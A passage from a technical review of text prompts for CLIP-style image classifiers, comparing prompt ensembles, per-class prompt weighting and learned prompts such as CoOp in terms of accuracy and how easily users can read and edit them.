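A *prompt ensemble* averages the vectors of several prompts for the same class, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a picture of a dog", so that the result depends less on any one wording. *CARPRT* (2026) weights the prompts differently for each class, using weights estimated from unlabelled images. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) reports that the separation between clean and altered images depended on the prompt, so it combines several prompts to detect altered images.

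Averaging prompts can't correct an error they all share. For example, ten ways of writing "pet" still describe every pet breed, and ten sentences with "no pedestrians" still mention pedestrians. But the user can read every sentence in the ensemble and remove or replace any of them.

*Learned prompts* are less readable. CoOp replaces the template's words with learned vectors that have the same length as those of real words, as *FA* (2025) explains, but need not correspond to any word. The user can still read "dog" but not the rest of the prompt, and if the prompt is meant to stand for the unknown, there may be nothing meaningful to read at all.

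A learned prompt can work better than a handwritten one on the images used to train it, but CoOp's weaker results on wildlife photographs suggest that the benefit may not carry over to other images.

Some methods keep readable text alongside the trained parts. He and colleagues start from full sentences about visual features, but the layers they then train also affect how well an image matches each sentence. *Beyond Raw Similarity* (2026) keeps the original "a photo of a …" prompt frozen and trains a copy of it. Users can still read the original definition in the frozen prompt, but the trained copy may no longer match it. If a manufacturer changes an exclusion from "heavy rain" to "rain", someone can edit the readable prompt in seconds, but the learned one may need new images and more training.
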